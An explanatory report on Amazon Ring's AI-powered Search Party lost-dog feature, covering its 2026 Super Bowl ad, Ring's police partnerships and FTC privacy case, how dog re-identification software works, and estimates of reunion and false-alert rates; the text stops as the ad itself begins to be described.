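# Ring's Search Party Super Bowl advertisement and the dispute over searchable home cameras

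## What was Ring before the Super Bowl advertisement?

Ring is Amazon's home security company, best known for its doorbell cameras. On February 8, 2026, it used its first Super Bowl advertisement to promote Search Party, a feature that uses AI to search recordings from nearby outdoor Ring cameras for a lost dog. Many viewers saw the feature as a neighborhood surveillance system. KFYR's *Amazon's Ring Cancels Partnership Amid Backlash From Super Bowl Ad* (2026) reports that on February 12, Ring confirmed it had dropped a planned partnership with Flock Safety, a company that sells license plate readers and other surveillance systems to police. Ring kept Search Party, which had no connection with Flock, according to Fortune's *Amazon's Ring decides maybe partnering with a police surveillance firm* (2026).

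### What the cameras record and where the video goes

A Ring doorbell contains a camera, a motion sensor, a microphone and a speaker. When someone presses the button or walks past the sensor, the camera starts recording and sends the video over the home's Wi-Fi to Ring's servers. The owner gets a phone alert and can watch live and talk to whoever is at the door. Ring's floodlight cameras and other indoor and outdoor models work similarly. A camera by a front door often also records the sidewalk and the house across the street, so Ring's customers film many bystanders, including neighbors, visitors and delivery workers.

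Ring's cameras are "cloud-connected", meaning that their footage is stored on the company's computers. Without a subscription, owners get alerts and live video but no stored recordings. With one, they can keep recordings for up to 180 days. Some wired models can also record around the clock, even outside the zones the owner has marked for motion alerts. Amazon offers an AI search tool for finding particular moments in the stored video.

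Ring does its heavier AI processing in the cloud too. Siminoff, Ring's founder, argues that models built into a camera go out of date too quickly to be worth the engineering, according to TBPN Digest's *Ring founder Jamie Siminoff* (2026), a summary of a January 2026 interview. Cloud processing also lets Ring add features to cameras installed years ago without the owner doing anything, which matters a good deal for Search Party.

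Central storage also affects who else can watch the video. Ring's default encryption keeps out third parties but not Ring, according to Mozilla Foundation's *Ring Doorbell Pro Privacy Review*. Owners could choose end-to-end encryption, which keeps the keys only on their own devices, but they then lost person detection, AI video search and several other features. In fall 2026 Ring began to roll out a new scheme under which it is said to hold the key for only 24 hours, according to *Ring = ICE*, a page by Fight for the Future, a digital rights group that campaigns against Ring.

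### From Doorbot to Amazon

Siminoff (2023), in *Our Continued Innovation and Evolution*, traces the company's founding to his garage, where he was tinkering, kept missing people at the door, and wondered why he could not answer it from his new smartphone. The product reached the public in 2013 as Doorbot. A crowdfunding campaign raised $364,000, and Siminoff went on the television show *Shark Tank* to ask for $700,000 more. He turned down the one offer he got, but later estimated that the appearance brought in $5 million in extra sales. Doorbot became Ring in September 2014.

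Investors put more than $200 million into the company over the next few years. But by late 2017 it was short of cash, reportedly spending $10 to $12 million a month while it fought a lawsuit from the alarm company ADT. Amazon, already an investor, agreed to buy Ring in February 2018 and completed the purchase that April. Press reports at the time put the price at $1 billion or more, but Newsio's *Ring founder 'backs the blue,' says AI is helping Amazon-owned doorbell unit* (2025) gives it as $839 million. Emails that a congressional investigation later uncovered indicate that Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive, wanted Ring more for its market share than for its technology.

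### Neighbors and the police

A month after the purchase, Ring launched Neighbors, a local social network where people post safety news, videos and lost-pet reports. Posts are anonymous, and users see those from within about five miles of their home. People can join without a Ring camera, but the app gave camera owners an obvious place to post their clips. Police departments that signed up with Ring could post bulletins there and ask residents for video.

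By August 2019 Ring had partnerships with 400 police forces. It gave some departments free cameras to give residents, and some cities subsidized purchases with public money. Officers were helping to distribute cameras whose footage they would later request. Civil liberties groups objected to this as much as to the cameras themselves. Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, called the result a private surveillance network. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), another digital rights group, argued that apps like Neighbors encourage people to report "suspicious" behavior in ways that amount to racial profiling.

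To use the request tool, an officer marked an area on a map, chose a time and entered a case number. Ring then asked camera owners in that area whether they would share their recordings. In November 2019 Ring told Ed Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts who had been pressing it for answers, that one request could cover at most 12 hours of footage from the previous 45 days, within half a square mile. The officer did not have to provide evidence of a crime. Markey called Ring "an open door" for violations of privacy and civil liberties.

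Ring's main defense was that owners could refuse to give police their video, which protected owners but not people walking past. But in July 2022, Amazon told Markey that Ring had already given police video without the owner's permission at least 11 times that year, under its emergency policy.

From 2021, police had to post their requests for footage publicly in Ring's Neighbors app. Ring shut down the request tool in January 2024, saying it wanted to move Neighbors away from its focus on crime. Police could still get footage with a warrant or in an emergency.

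### The Federal Trade Commission case

Ring's police partnerships drew the most public criticism in those years, but its worst privacy failures on record happened inside the company. On May 31, 2023, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, sued Ring in federal court. According to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2023), before September 2017 Ring gave every employee, and hundreds of contractors in Ukraine, full access to every customer's videos, whether or not they needed it for their jobs. For example, an engineer who worked on floodlight cameras could open footage from inside a customer's bedroom. Ring stored the videos unencrypted, and until July 2017 nothing stopped staff from downloading them.

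Between June and August 2017, at least one employee used that access to watch thousands of recordings from the cameras of at least 81 women, looking for devices with names such as "Master Bedroom." A colleague noticed what Ring's systems had missed, but her supervisor at first told her that it was normal for an engineer to view so many accounts. Ring eventually fired him and narrowed access, but in January 2018 another employee used a female co-worker's email address to find her camera and watched her stored video. Ring did not require most staff to get a customer's consent before opening a private recording until February 2019. The FTC alleged that Ring had done so little monitoring before then that it does not know how many such cases there were.

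Staff also watched private video as part of their work, for instance to label people and objects so that Ring could train its algorithms. Ring relied on a passage about product improvement deep in its terms of service for permission, but the FTC did not regard that as consent.

Outsiders also compromised about 55,000 US accounts between January 2019 and March 2020, using passwords they had guessed or found in leaks from other companies. Ring accepted passwords as weak as "abcd1234" and did too little to block repeated guesses. In May 2019 it introduced two-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity such as a texted code, but made it optional, and fewer than 2% of customers turned it on that year. In at least 910 of the compromised accounts, intruders are known to have done more than log in, such as opening a stored video, a live stream or the customer's profile. Some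 spoke through the cameras to threaten people or shout racist slurs at children. The FTC's press release implied that hackers had reached the videos and profiles of all 55,000 customers, but its complaint is more carefully worded, so 910 is the safer figure for intrusions that went beyond the login.

Ring settled without admitting or denying the allegations. In a statement to the news site PYMNTS, reproduced in *Amazon's Ring and FTC Settle Charges of Privacy Violations*, the company denied breaking the law and said it had dealt with the problems on its own years before the settlement, and well before the FTC began its inquiry. The complaint partly supports this, as it dates most of the fixes to 2018 and 2019. It dates one of them to February 2018, when Ring was trying to look more attractive to buyers.

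A federal judge signed the FTC's *Stipulated Order for Injunction and Monetary Judgment* (2023) on June 16, 2023. The order required Ring to pay $5.8 million, and in April 2024 the FTC announced that it was refunding more than $5.6 million of that to customers in 117,044 payments. Ring also had to delete the recordings from before March 2018 that its staff had reviewed and annotated for research, along with any face embeddings (lists of numbers that software computes from a picture of a face) from that period. It had to delete the models and algorithms it had developed from those recordings too, unless its chief executive swore that this was technically infeasible.

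The order requires Ring to run a privacy and security program for 20 years, with an outside assessment every two years. Ring must log each time a worker opens a customer's recording. Its staff may watch private video only for listed reasons, such as a legal demand, an investigation of illegal activity, the prevention of harm, or the customer's express consent. Clicking "agree" on general terms of use does not count as consent. For the same 20 years, Ring may not misrepresent to what extent, or why, it accesses or discloses customers' video.

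These viewing rules apply to people. The order has no matching consent requirement for software that analyzes recordings, such as Search Party.

### Siminoff leaves and comes back

Siminoff had already stepped down as chief executive when the FTC sued. In March 2023 he became "Chief Inventor," and Liz Hamren, a former executive at the chat company Discord, replaced him. He left Amazon later that year. Amazon had offered him other work, but he told an interviewer in Newsio, "I'm either all in or I'm all out."

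Ring closed the police request tool under Hamren. In 2024 it also adopted a softer motto, "Keep people close to what's important." In April 2025 Siminoff replaced Hamren, returning as a vice president in charge of Ring and three related Amazon businesses, which GeekWire listed as Blink security cameras, the Key garage delivery service and the Sidewalk wireless network.

In public, Siminoff talked mostly about invention. In Amazon's interview *5 questions with Ring founder Jamie Siminoff*, he recalls checking on his home during that year's Los Angeles wildfires and says of AI that "we're just scratching the surface." The interview does not mention crime or the police. He was more direct inside the company. Business Insider obtained his April 2025 memo, which, according to heise online's *Videos from Ring door cameras will soon end up with the police*, restored the motto of his first term,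 "Make neighborhoods safer," and called for AI in every product. The idea behind the motto is as old as the brand. In a 2014 blog post that the FTC quoted in its complaint, Ring explained its name as the ring of security it would create around a customer's home, "and then in time your community."

Ring resumed its work with police when it brought back the motto. By July 2025 it was preparing a new way for police to ask owners for footage. This became Community Requests, a tool that the police equipment company Axon administers with Ring. EFF responded on its Deeplinks blog, in *Amazon Ring Cashes in on Techno-Authoritarianism and Mass Surveillance* (2025), that Ring was undoing many of its recent reforms, and warned of a further feature that would let police request live video from people's cameras. Siminoff was open about his support for the police, and the headline on his interview that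 September had him saying that he "backs the blue," an American phrase for such support. In October Ring launched Search Party and announced the Flock plan.

Siminoff, who had brought Ring back to police work, also introduced Search Party to the Super Bowl audience. He narrated the advertisement and appeared in it with his dog, Biscuit, according to iSpot's *Ring Super Bowl Commercials*. *With Ring, American Consumers Built a Surveillance Dragnet*, from the technology site 404 Media, starts with the company's history, telling Americans that it is time to "refamiliarize" themselves with Ring. Siminoff kept his role after the backlash. In November 2026 he was still speaking for Ring, about a flying indoor camera and a roving one, as Gil (2026) reported in *Amazon's New Ring Security Cameras Can Fly Around Your House*.

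### How many Ring cameras are there?

The usual figure is more than 100 million worldwide. It comes from the company, in the January 2026 interview with Siminoff that TBPN Digest summarized. Other outlets have repeated it, but The Mainstream's *Amazon's Ring launches AI-powered app store to expand beyond home security* (2026), for instance, gives the number without a source, so the repetition adds no support.

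The word in both places is "deployed," which could easily mean every camera Ring has ever shipped. Ring has sold cameras for over a decade, and people replace them, move house or let the battery die. If the figure is a running total, fewer cameras are still recording, perhaps far fewer.

The market research firm Parks Associates estimates in *Cameras at the Crossroads* that 27% of US households with internet access, or roughly 33 million homes, own a video doorbell of some brand. Ring leads that market but shares it with Google Nest, Blink and at least seven others, so fewer than 33 million American homes have a Ring doorbell. This is consistent with Ring's own number, since many homes have several cameras, some have cameras but no doorbell, and Ring sells abroad.

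Ring probably had tens of millions of working cameras at the start of 2026, and likely no more than about 100 million. A search like the one in the advertisement covers fewer, because it excludes indoor cameras and cameras outside the United States. Ring has not published a count of the cameras that remain.

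## How does Search Party look for a lost dog?

A search begins with a post in Ring's app and, if it works, ends with a camera owner telling the dog's owner about a sighting. Ring has described the steps in between in some detail but has published very little about the matching software.

### From the lost-dog post to the alert

The owner of a lost dog first writes a post in the Ring app with a photo and a description. The app then guides the owner through starting a Search Party, according to Ring's help page, *Keeping your community safe with Search Party*. The owner needs a free Neighbors account, but not a Ring camera or a subscription. While the search runs, a "Search Party" banner appears below the dog's photo.

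Ring centers the search on the dog owner's home. In the FAQ on its product page, Ring describes this and the post's visibility to everyone in the area as protections against misuse. Ring does not explain there how it confirms the address of someone who owns no Ring device. Because the search is tied to the home, it does not help an owner whose dog bolts on a camping trip far away.

The software then searches saved clips from the participating cameras. According to Popular Science's *How the Ring Search Party feature works*, cameras record these clips when they sense motion, so Ring does not use anyone's live feed. If a clip seems to show the missing dog, the camera's owner gets an alert that says "Your camera may have spotted a missing dog!" and includes the clip and the photo from the post. The dog's owner receives nothing at this stage.

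The camera owner can send the clip, call the dog's owner, write a message or do nothing, as the technology journalist David Pogue explained in *The Ring Super Bowl Ad* (2026), based on an interview with Siminoff. Chris, a camera owner in Lehigh Acres, Florida, who helped return a dog this way, told Amazon the alert was useful because people who have not seen the post have no reason to check their cameras every time something runs past.

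When a camera owner shares a clip, Ring posts it as a comment under the lost-dog post, which people across the neighborhood can read. The Mozilla Foundation points out that Ring also keeps recordings people share on Neighbors, whatever subscription they have. Camera owners who don't want to publish a view of their street can call or write instead.

The search ends after "a few hours" unless the dog's owner confirms that the dog is still missing. Ring doesn't give a more exact time limit. If the search ends, the owner can start another.

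### How software can match a dog

Ring has not published its matching method. Engineers call the general problem re-identification, which means recognizing the same animal, person or object in images taken by different cameras or at different times. They usually solve it in four steps: detection, embedding, comparison and thresholding.

A detection model first goes through frames of a clip and draws a box around anything it classifies as a dog. If it finds no dog, the system stops processing the clip. This saves a lot of computing, because people, cars and swaying branches also set off the cameras.

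A second model turns the picture inside each box into an embedding, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers. Engineers train this model on many photographs of dogs, adjusting it until pictures of the same dog produce more similar lists than pictures of different dogs. Together the numbers capture features such as ear shape and coat color, though no single number has to represent any one feature. Hope Paws Support Fund's *AI for Lost Pets* (2026), a guide for pet owners, lists features that photo matching relies on, including face and ear shape, fur color and pattern, and body proportions. It recommends a clear picture of the face, a full side view and a close-up of any markings. A doorbell camera that films a dog trotting past at night may not capture any of these well.

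The software then compares the embedding of the photo in the post with the embedding of each dog in the recordings. A common measure is cosine similarity, which treats the two lists as arrows and measures how closely they point in the same direction:

similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a · b means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results, and |a| and |b| are the lengths of the arrows. Suppose each embedding had only three numbers. The lost dog's photo gives (0.8, 0.6, 0), a dog on one porch gives (0.6, 0.8, 0) and a dog on another gives (0, 0.6, 0.8). All three arrows have length 1, so the first porch dog scores 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96 and the second scores 0.36. With a threshold of 0.9, only the owner of the first camera would get an alert.

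If that threshold is low, camera owners get more alerts about the wrong dog, but if it is high, the software misses the right dog when it is wet, half hidden or walking away. Pictures of two different yellow Labradors may also score nearly as high as two pictures of the same one, and no threshold can fix that. Ring can probably use a fairly low threshold, because the camera owner compares the two dogs before contacting anyone. But people who get too many bad alerts will stop looking at them.

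A newer approach is to give both pictures to a general-purpose vision model and ask whether they show the same dog. This is simpler to build but costs more per comparison. Siminoff told GeekWire in 2025 that Ring could not have built Search Party at a reasonable cost even two years earlier, which is consistent with either design.

### What has Ring disclosed about the search?

According to Pogue, the software considers the dog's breed, size, fur pattern and markings, as well as when and where it escaped. The time and place help rule out some clips, such as those from before the dog got out, even if they show a similar dog. Ring says that Search Party does not use AI to identify pet owners or other people.

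Ring has not named the model, given its threshold, or disclosed how far from the dog's home the search extends. Ring's *How Search Party for Dogs Is Reuniting Pets with Their Owners* (2026) describes a husky-shepherd mix called Lainey who wandered about a mile and a half from her home in Surprise, Arizona, before a neighbor reported a sighting. The story does not establish even a minimum search radius, because Ring does not say that a camera match led to the sighting, and the neighbor may simply have read the post about Lainey.

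A smaller radius might be enough for most searches. Julie Castle told AARP, an organization for older Americans, that around 70% of lost dogs stay within a few blocks of home. Castle runs Best Friends Animal Society, an animal welfare group that works with Ring. A smaller radius would also involve fewer households. Doubling the radius quadruples the area, and in an evenly built suburb it would roughly quadruple the number of cameras.

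Search Party almost certainly looks for the dog on Ring's servers, in recordings the company already stores, so it can analyze only video that those servers can decrypt. Ring's own wording is unclear about where the processing runs. The company writes that "your cameras use AI" to look for the dog, which suggests that each camera does its own searching. But The Verge's *Ring’s new Search Party feature is on by default; should you opt out?* (2025) puts the analysis in Ring's cloud, where the company already checks footage for people, vehicles and packages. Cloud processing is also more likely because Search Party works only on saved video and supports every model of Ring doorbell, however old, and because Siminoff prefers cloud processing in general.

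It is also unclear what happens to the results when nothing matches. If Ring uses embeddings, it could delete them after each search or keep them to speed up the next one. Stored embeddings, each with a time and a camera location, would amount to an index of the dogs that pass people's houses. Ring has not said whether it keeps anything like this.

Ring also hasn't said how far back the software looks. *The "Search Party" Backfire*, a post on the website of a Minnesota law journal, warns that months of stored footage create a huge searchable database of neighborhood activity. Finding a dog that escaped this morning doesn't require video from last spring, so Ring could rule out searches of old footage by publishing a time limit.

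### Which cameras take part?

All Ring doorbells, floodlight cameras and spotlight cameras can take part in Search Party, according to Tom's Guide's *Ring's new Search Party feature can help you find your lost dog*. The Stick Up Cam and the Outdoor Cam, which work both indoors and outdoors, can take part only if the owner has set their "Install Type" to Outdoor. Ring excludes its indoor cameras.

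To be included in a search, a camera must also have saved video, which requires a subscription. Consumer Reports lists plans starting at $5 a month for one camera, or $10 for any number. People without a subscription can still ask their neighborhood for help finding a dog.

Ring turned Search Party on by default. Siminoff told customers in an email that they could always turn it off. The Verge's reviewer checked her cameras the same week and found that Ring had already enabled it on all of them. She thought the default would make the feature much more effective, but that Ring should have asked first.

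She is probably right about the effect. Few Ring customers turned on two-factor authentication in 2019, when it was optional. Helping to find a neighbor's dog is more appealing than typing in a code, but Search Party would still have had far fewer cameras if owners had to turn it on themselves.

### How do owners turn it off?

To turn off Search Party, the account owner opens the menu at the top left of the Ring app, chooses Control Center and then Search Party, and disables "Search for Lost Pets". A blue pet icon beside that setting turns the feature on or off for each camera. Engadget's *Here's how to disable Ring's creepy Search Party feature* tells owners to repeat the process for every camera.

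Only the account owner can change the Search Party setting. Relatives or housemates with shared access receive the alerts and can share clips, so one member of a household can share a clip that another would have kept private.

When a household turns off the setting, Ring stops checking its clips for lost pets and stops sending it alerts about them. The cameras keep recording, and the owner can still start a search for their own dog. A neighbor's camera may still film the owner's front yard, and the owner can't control whether Ring searches those recordings.

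The setting is called "Lost Pets," but for now it searches only for dogs. Ring said in 2025 that it planned to add cats and other animals, and it still planned to add cats when AARP wrote about the feature. Ring could add them under the same switch, and the cameras of owners who had left it on for dogs would then search for cats as well.

### Does ignoring an alert count as opting out?

Siminoff has compared getting an alert to finding a dog in your backyard, reading its collar and deciding whether to call the number. In his interview with Pogue, he said of Ring's customers, "It's your camera. It's your data. You're controlling it."

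He is right that doing nothing keeps the video from the neighbors. Ring doesn't send the dog's owner a clip unless someone with access to the camera chooses to share it, and a person who ignores an alert stays anonymous.

Ignoring an alert does not keep the owner's video out of the search. By the time an alert arrives, Ring's software has already compared the dogs in the camera's recordings with the photo. Most owners whose cameras take part in a search probably never get an alert, because the dog did not pass their house. The comparison to finding a stray dog in the backyard fails for the same reason. People who find a stray in the yard have done the looking themselves, whereas Ring searches the recordings first and contacts the owner only if it finds something.

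EFF's Deeplinks post *No One, Including Our Furry Friends, Will Be Safer* (2026) objects to the scanning of footage across a neighborhood's cameras, which happens whether or not anyone shares a clip. The Verge's reviewer objected more narrowly that she had asked Ring to look for packages but never for dogs. She considered this a matter of consent more than of privacy, and she left the feature on.

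The critics are right about the order of events, but it is harder to say how much harm the scan itself does. Ring already holds the recordings, and for many customers it already analyzes them for other purposes. If Ring discards everything that does not match, it learns almost nothing new about the camera's owner from a search for a dog. If it keeps the results, it gains a record of which dogs pass which houses, and when. That record could also reveal the movements of the people walking many of those dogs, who have no setting to turn off the scan.

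Ring's own FAQ uses "opt out" as the critics do, to mean turning off Search Party for cameras in Control Center. It lists ignoring or muting notifications as a separate choice. An owner who doesn't want their cameras used in a search has to change the setting before a neighbor's dog goes missing.

### Fire Watch

Ring uses much the same design to look for wildfires. When Watch Duty, a nonprofit that tracks wildfires, reports one near a customer's home, Ring sends the customer an alert. AI software then checks eligible outdoor cameras for flames and smoke. This check requires a subscription, but the alert does not. As with a lost dog, a report from someone else starts the search, and the camera's owner decides whether to share what it finds.

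An owner who agrees to share sends Watch Duty a continuing series of still images, with the camera's location and the time of each image. Watch Duty may put these on its public map, where firefighters and residents can see them. Sharing stops after 24 hours unless the owner extends it, and Ring sends a reminder after 23 hours. The owner has to agree again for each new fire.

Ring says that Fire Watch runs only during known fires. The company warns that the software can miss fires and raise false alarms, and it tells customers not to rely on it for safety. Owners can turn Fire Watch off separately from the dog search, under "Natural Hazards".

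### When did Search Party launch, and where does it work now?

Ring announced Search Party at an Amazon event in September 2025 and said it would reach American users in November. Popular Science dates the start of the rollout to September. The setting appeared in some customers' apps within days of the announcement, which may explain why accounts of the launch differ by a month or two. At first only people with Ring cameras could start a search, but in February 2026 Ring began letting anyone in the United States start one.

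Search Party has since expanded to the United Kingdom. Wilmot (2026), in *Ring launches new feature that helps neighbours share local alerts*, reported in September that Ring would bring its local network there, spelled "Neighbours", and that the launch would include Search Party. Eastern Eye's *Amazon’s Ring Takes Aim at Neighbourhood WhatsApp Groups* (2026) gave the date as October 21. Ring's help page listed only the United States in June 2026 but listed both countries by early November, so older copies of the page and of the FAQ are out of date on this point.

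As of December 2026, Search Party works in the United States and the United Kingdom, and only for dogs. In the United States, the feature is on unless a camera's owner turns it off. Ring's help page gives British owners the same steps for turning it off but does not state whether it is on by default for them.

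## How often does Search Party find a dog?

Ring's own count is about one dog a day. In February 2026 Amazon announced that Search Party had helped bring home "more than a dog a day" since its launch. Pogue, who interviewed Siminoff that month, reported that over 100 customers got their dogs back in the first 90 days, or about 1.1 a day. Both figures probably come from the same count, so one doesn't confirm the other.

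The count is also old. Amazon announced it when it opened Search Party to people without Ring cameras, and AARP's *Have Fido or Sparkles Gone Missing?*, published after the Super Bowl, still gives one dog a day. Ring does not appear to have released a newer figure, but the number has probably risen because many more people can now start a search.

### What share of lost dogs is that?

People made more than 1 million reports of lost or found pets on Neighbors in 2025, according to Amazon. At one reunion a day, Search Party would return 365 dogs a year:

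365 / 1,000,000 = 0.0365%, or about one reunion for every 2,700 reports

This ratio understates how often a search succeeds. The reports include found pets as well as lost ones, and cats and other animals as well as dogs. A dog's owner and its finder may both report it. Most of the 2025 reports came before Search Party launched, and until February 2026 only people with Ring cameras could start a search. Ring may also miss some successes. Its FAQ invites owners to update their posts when a dog comes home and to email their stories, but some people will do neither.

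If only one report in ten came from someone who could have started a search for a dog, that would leave 100,000 reports a year. The share ending in a Search Party reunion would still be only 0.37%, or about one in 270. Ring's figures are too limited to calculate a more exact rate, but in its first months the feature appears to have found a small fraction of the dogs that people reported missing on Neighbors.

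### Would these dogs have come home anyway?

Many of the dogs found with Search Party would have gotten home without it, because most lost dogs do. *Frequency of Lost Dogs and Cats in the United States* (Weiss, Slater and Lord, 2012) describes a national telephone survey, conducted in the fall of 2010, of 1,015 households that had owned a dog or cat in the previous five years. Of these households, 110 had lost a dog. Owners got back 101 of the 109 dogs whose outcome they reported, or 93%. They found 49 by searching the neighborhood, and 20 came back on their own. Another 15 were returned because of a tag or microchip, neighbors brought home 7, and 6 were recovered through animal control.

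The 93% is probably too high for the dogs in Search Party posts. The survey counted any dog whose owner considered it lost, including one that was "gone longer than expected," so some of these dogs may have been away for only an hour.

*Search and identification methods that owners use to find a lost dog* (2007), an earlier study of harder cases, covers 187 dogs lost in one Ohio county in the summer of 2005. Owners recovered 132 of them, or 71%, after a median of two days. Just over a third of the recovered dogs came back through a call or visit to an animal agency, 18% through a license tag and 15% through neighborhood signs.

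If these rates applied to Search Party, only about 26 to 106 of its 365 dogs a year would have stayed lost without it. The true number could fall outside that range, since a dog still missing when a camera films it is not a typical lost dog. But the surveys do rule out the claim that about 80% of lost cats and dogs are never found, since even cats had a recovery rate of 75% in the national survey. *Beyond Humans* (De Marsico, Jain and Miglino, 2026), a paper on animal face recognition, repeats the 80% figure from a company's blog.

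Weiss and colleagues estimated from their survey that American owners had lost about 10.9 million dogs in five years and never recovered 766,000 of them, or roughly 153,000 a year. Even if every dog reunited through Search Party would otherwise have stayed lost, 365 reunions would be about 0.24% of that yearly loss. The estimate rests on eight unrecovered dogs, so the real loss could easily be half or twice as large.

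Search Party might do more good by keeping dogs out of shelters. Kremer (2021), in *A New Web-Based Tool for RTO-Focused Animal Shelter Data Analysis*, reports that 3,226 American shelters and rescue groups returned 39% of their stray dogs to owners in 2019. The city shelter in Dallas returned 48%. *The Impact of Incorporating Multiple Best Practices on Live Outcomes* reports a rate of only 13% in Memphis between 2017 and 2021. Some strays have no owner to go back to, but people who find a lost dog often fail to trace an owner who is looking for it. Lord, Wittum and colleagues (2007), in *Search methods that people use to find owners of lost pets*, surveyed 156 people in Dayton, Ohio, who had found a pet, and reported that only 46% of the dogs got home.

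A camera alert could lead the owner to the street where the dog was found before anyone takes it away. Castle of Best Friends Animal Society told AARP that many shelters can hold an animal for only three to five days, and that bypassing the shelter would be "a big win." Ring has also committed $1 million to equip shelters with cameras, or about $250 per shelter if the money were split among all of the more than 4,000 shelters in the country.

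The shelter data also support searching close to home. Kremer measured how far from home about 5,200 dogs had gone before the Dallas shelter returned them to their owners. Of these, 42% had gone no more than a block and 70% no more than a mile. For 328 dogs in Memphis, the median was half a mile. Both sets of figures leave out dogs that never got home, which may have wandered farther.

Ring's success stories differ in how much the software contributed. Nyx, a dog in Wichita, Kansas, escaped through a hole under a fence. A neighbor shared a video that gave Nyx's owner her only lead, and she found him within 15 minutes. Lainey, the dog from Surprise, Arizona, is a weaker example. A couple of neighbors received alerts and contacted her owner, but Lainey was gone by the time he arrived. Several hours later, another person found her and kept her until he came. AARP does not say whether that person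 had received an alert. Amazon still lists Lainey among the dogs reunited through Search Party.

Other lost-pet services publish totals that are just as hard to interpret. PawBoost advertises 2,343,588 reunited pets on the home page of its *Lost and Found Pets Database* but doesn't say how many were found because of its alerts.

A reunion can help even if the dog would have come home eventually. A dog loose near traffic for fifteen minutes is much safer than one loose for two days, and its owner spends less time worrying. Ring's count of reunions does not include the time saved.

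### How accurate is software at recognizing dogs?

Ring has not published an accuracy figure for Search Party, so the closest evidence comes from academic tests. De Marsico and colleagues adapted a general image-recognition model to dog faces and tested it on 537 pictures of 93 dogs that were not in its training data. Given one reference picture of each dog, the model ranked the right dog first 84.34% of the time and among the top five 96.97% of the time. The best earlier method in their comparison ranked the right dog first about 40% of the time. When judging whether two pictures showed the same dog, the new model was right for 96.8% of pairs.

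Kudryavtsev, Borodin and colleagues (2026), in *From Visual to Multimodal*, trained their system on 1.9 million photos of about 695,000 animals, including pictures from a Russian lost-pet site. The system combines each photo with a description written by another AI model. In a test on the larger photo collection from which De Marsico and colleagues took their 93 dogs, it ranked the right dog first 78.18% of the time. The two scores are not directly comparable, because the tests used different sets of dogs. The papers also give different sizes for the full collection, 1,393 dogs in one and 2,483 in the other.

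Kudryavtsev and colleagues also report an equal error rate of 3.14%. At the threshold used for this figure, the software wrongly matches 3.14% of picture pairs that show different dogs and fails to match 3.14% of pairs that show the same dog.

Better accuracy takes more computing. The largest image model tested, working without descriptions, ranked the right dog first 74.75% of the time and processed 10 images a second. A much smaller model processed 211 a second but was right only 43.5% of the time. Ring has to make a similar choice between accuracy and speed for every search.

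Doorbell video is often dark or blurred, so finding a dog in it is probably harder than either test. The test pictures came from the web and were mostly sharp, and De Marsico and colleagues used faces with the eyes already level.

Recognition systems also tend to do worse on unfamiliar kinds of pictures. *ApexID* (2026) tested models on four collections of elephant, newt, gorilla and jaguar pictures that they had not seen in training. The best model ranked the right animal first 64.89% of the time on average. The test included no dogs, so the result is more a warning about new conditions than an estimate for Ring.

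Information about time and place can recover some of the lost accuracy. *Spotted* (Kelebek, Hindel and colleagues, 2026) matched leopards and hyenas from wildlife cameras, using where and when each picture was taken to judge which matches were feasible. This put the right animal in the top five more often than the best alternative did, by 9 percentage points on two collections and 2 on a third. Ring also uses the time and place of a dog's escape, so it may benefit similarly.

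The dog-ranking tests always include the right dog among the candidates, so they don't measure how well software rejects other dogs when the right one is absent. That is a large part of Ring's problem, because nearly all the dogs on camera in a real search are other people's pets.

### How many wrong alerts come with a right one?

A small error rate can produce many wrong alerts when the software checks thousands of dogs. Ring has not released the numbers needed to calculate its own rate, so this example uses assumptions:

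- 200 cameras take part in the search.
- Each camera records 20 sightings of other dogs.
- The software wrongly matches 1% of those sightings to the lost dog.
- The lost dog passes one camera, and the software recognizes it.

The cameras record 200 × 20 = 4,000 sightings of other dogs, and the software wrongly matches 1% of them, or 40, to the missing dog. If each match produces an alert, camera owners receive 40 wrong alerts and one correct one. Only 1 in 41 alerts, or 2.4%, shows the missing dog, even though the software correctly rejects 99% of the sightings of other dogs.

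The result depends heavily on the false-match rate:

| False-match rate | Wrong alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---:|---:|
| 3.14% | 126 | 0.8% |
| 1% | 40 | 2.4% |
| 0.1% | 4 | 20% |
| 0.01% | 0.4 | 71% |

The top row uses the equal error rate from Kudryavtsev and colleagues. A stricter threshold would move Ring down the table but would also miss more dogs, which the table does not count. Ruling out sightings by time and place would reduce wrong alerts without causing more missed dogs. If it removed half of the 4,000 sightings, the 40 wrong alerts would fall to 20.

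The false-match rate also varies from dog to dog, since common breeds have more lookalikes. In comments to AARP, Evelyn Ackley, who runs the volunteers at a New Jersey animal shelter, asked whether AI could tell one golden retriever from another and worried about giving owners false hope.

Camera owners check alerts before they reach the dog's owner, which stops most of the wrong ones. If camera owners dismissed nine out of ten wrong alerts, four of the 40 would reach the dog's owner. Four false leads in one evening could still be upsetting, and each might mean a drive to the wrong street.

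Forty wrong alerts spread over 200 cameras are a minor nuisance to the owners. But if the neighborhood had ten such searches a year, each camera would produce about two wrong alerts a year and one right alert every 20 years. Many people would stop checking the alerts long before the right one came. Ring's actual alerts may be far more accurate, and its reunions show that at least some people act on them.

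### What would Ring have to publish?

Ring could answer most of these questions with four counts from the same period: searches started, alerts sent, alerts confirmed by camera owners, and reunions that depended on an alert.

Dividing the number of dogs returned by the number of searches would give a proper success rate, unlike the comparison with 1 million mixed reports. Combined with the number of cameras in each search, the number of searches would also show how many households' recordings Ring checks for every dog it helps return.

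Comparing alerts sent with alerts confirmed would give only a rough idea of how often the software is wrong, because people may ignore an alert that shows the right dog. Ring would need to ask them whether the alert showed the wrong dog or they just didn't want to get involved. Siminoff told AARP that Ring deletes the exchange when a camera owner declines, but the company could keep a tally of the answers without keeping the video.

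To find out which reunions depended on an alert, Ring could ask owners how they got their dogs back, whether through a camera sighting, the post itself, a tag, a shelter, or the dog's own return. People posted about lost dogs on Neighbors for years before Search Party existed, so Ring could also compare, before and after the launch, how often and how quickly owners reported their dogs found. If recoveries improved most in neighborhoods with many participating cameras, that would be good evidence that the alerts bring dogs home.

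## How did the public and politicians react to the advertisement?

Search Party had been running for months and had attracted little attention when Ring advertised it during the Super Bowl on February 8, 2026. In surveys, viewers rated the ad well above average. But over the following days, negative posts about Ring outnumbered positive ones by more than three to one, and two Democrats in Congress wrote letters of complaint before the end of the month.

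### What did the advertisement show?

In the 30-second ad, "Be a Hero in Your Neighborhood," a girl and her father look for a missing yellow Labrador called Milo. Siminoff, who narrates, explains that when someone reports a lost pet in the Ring app, nearby cameras use AI to search for it.

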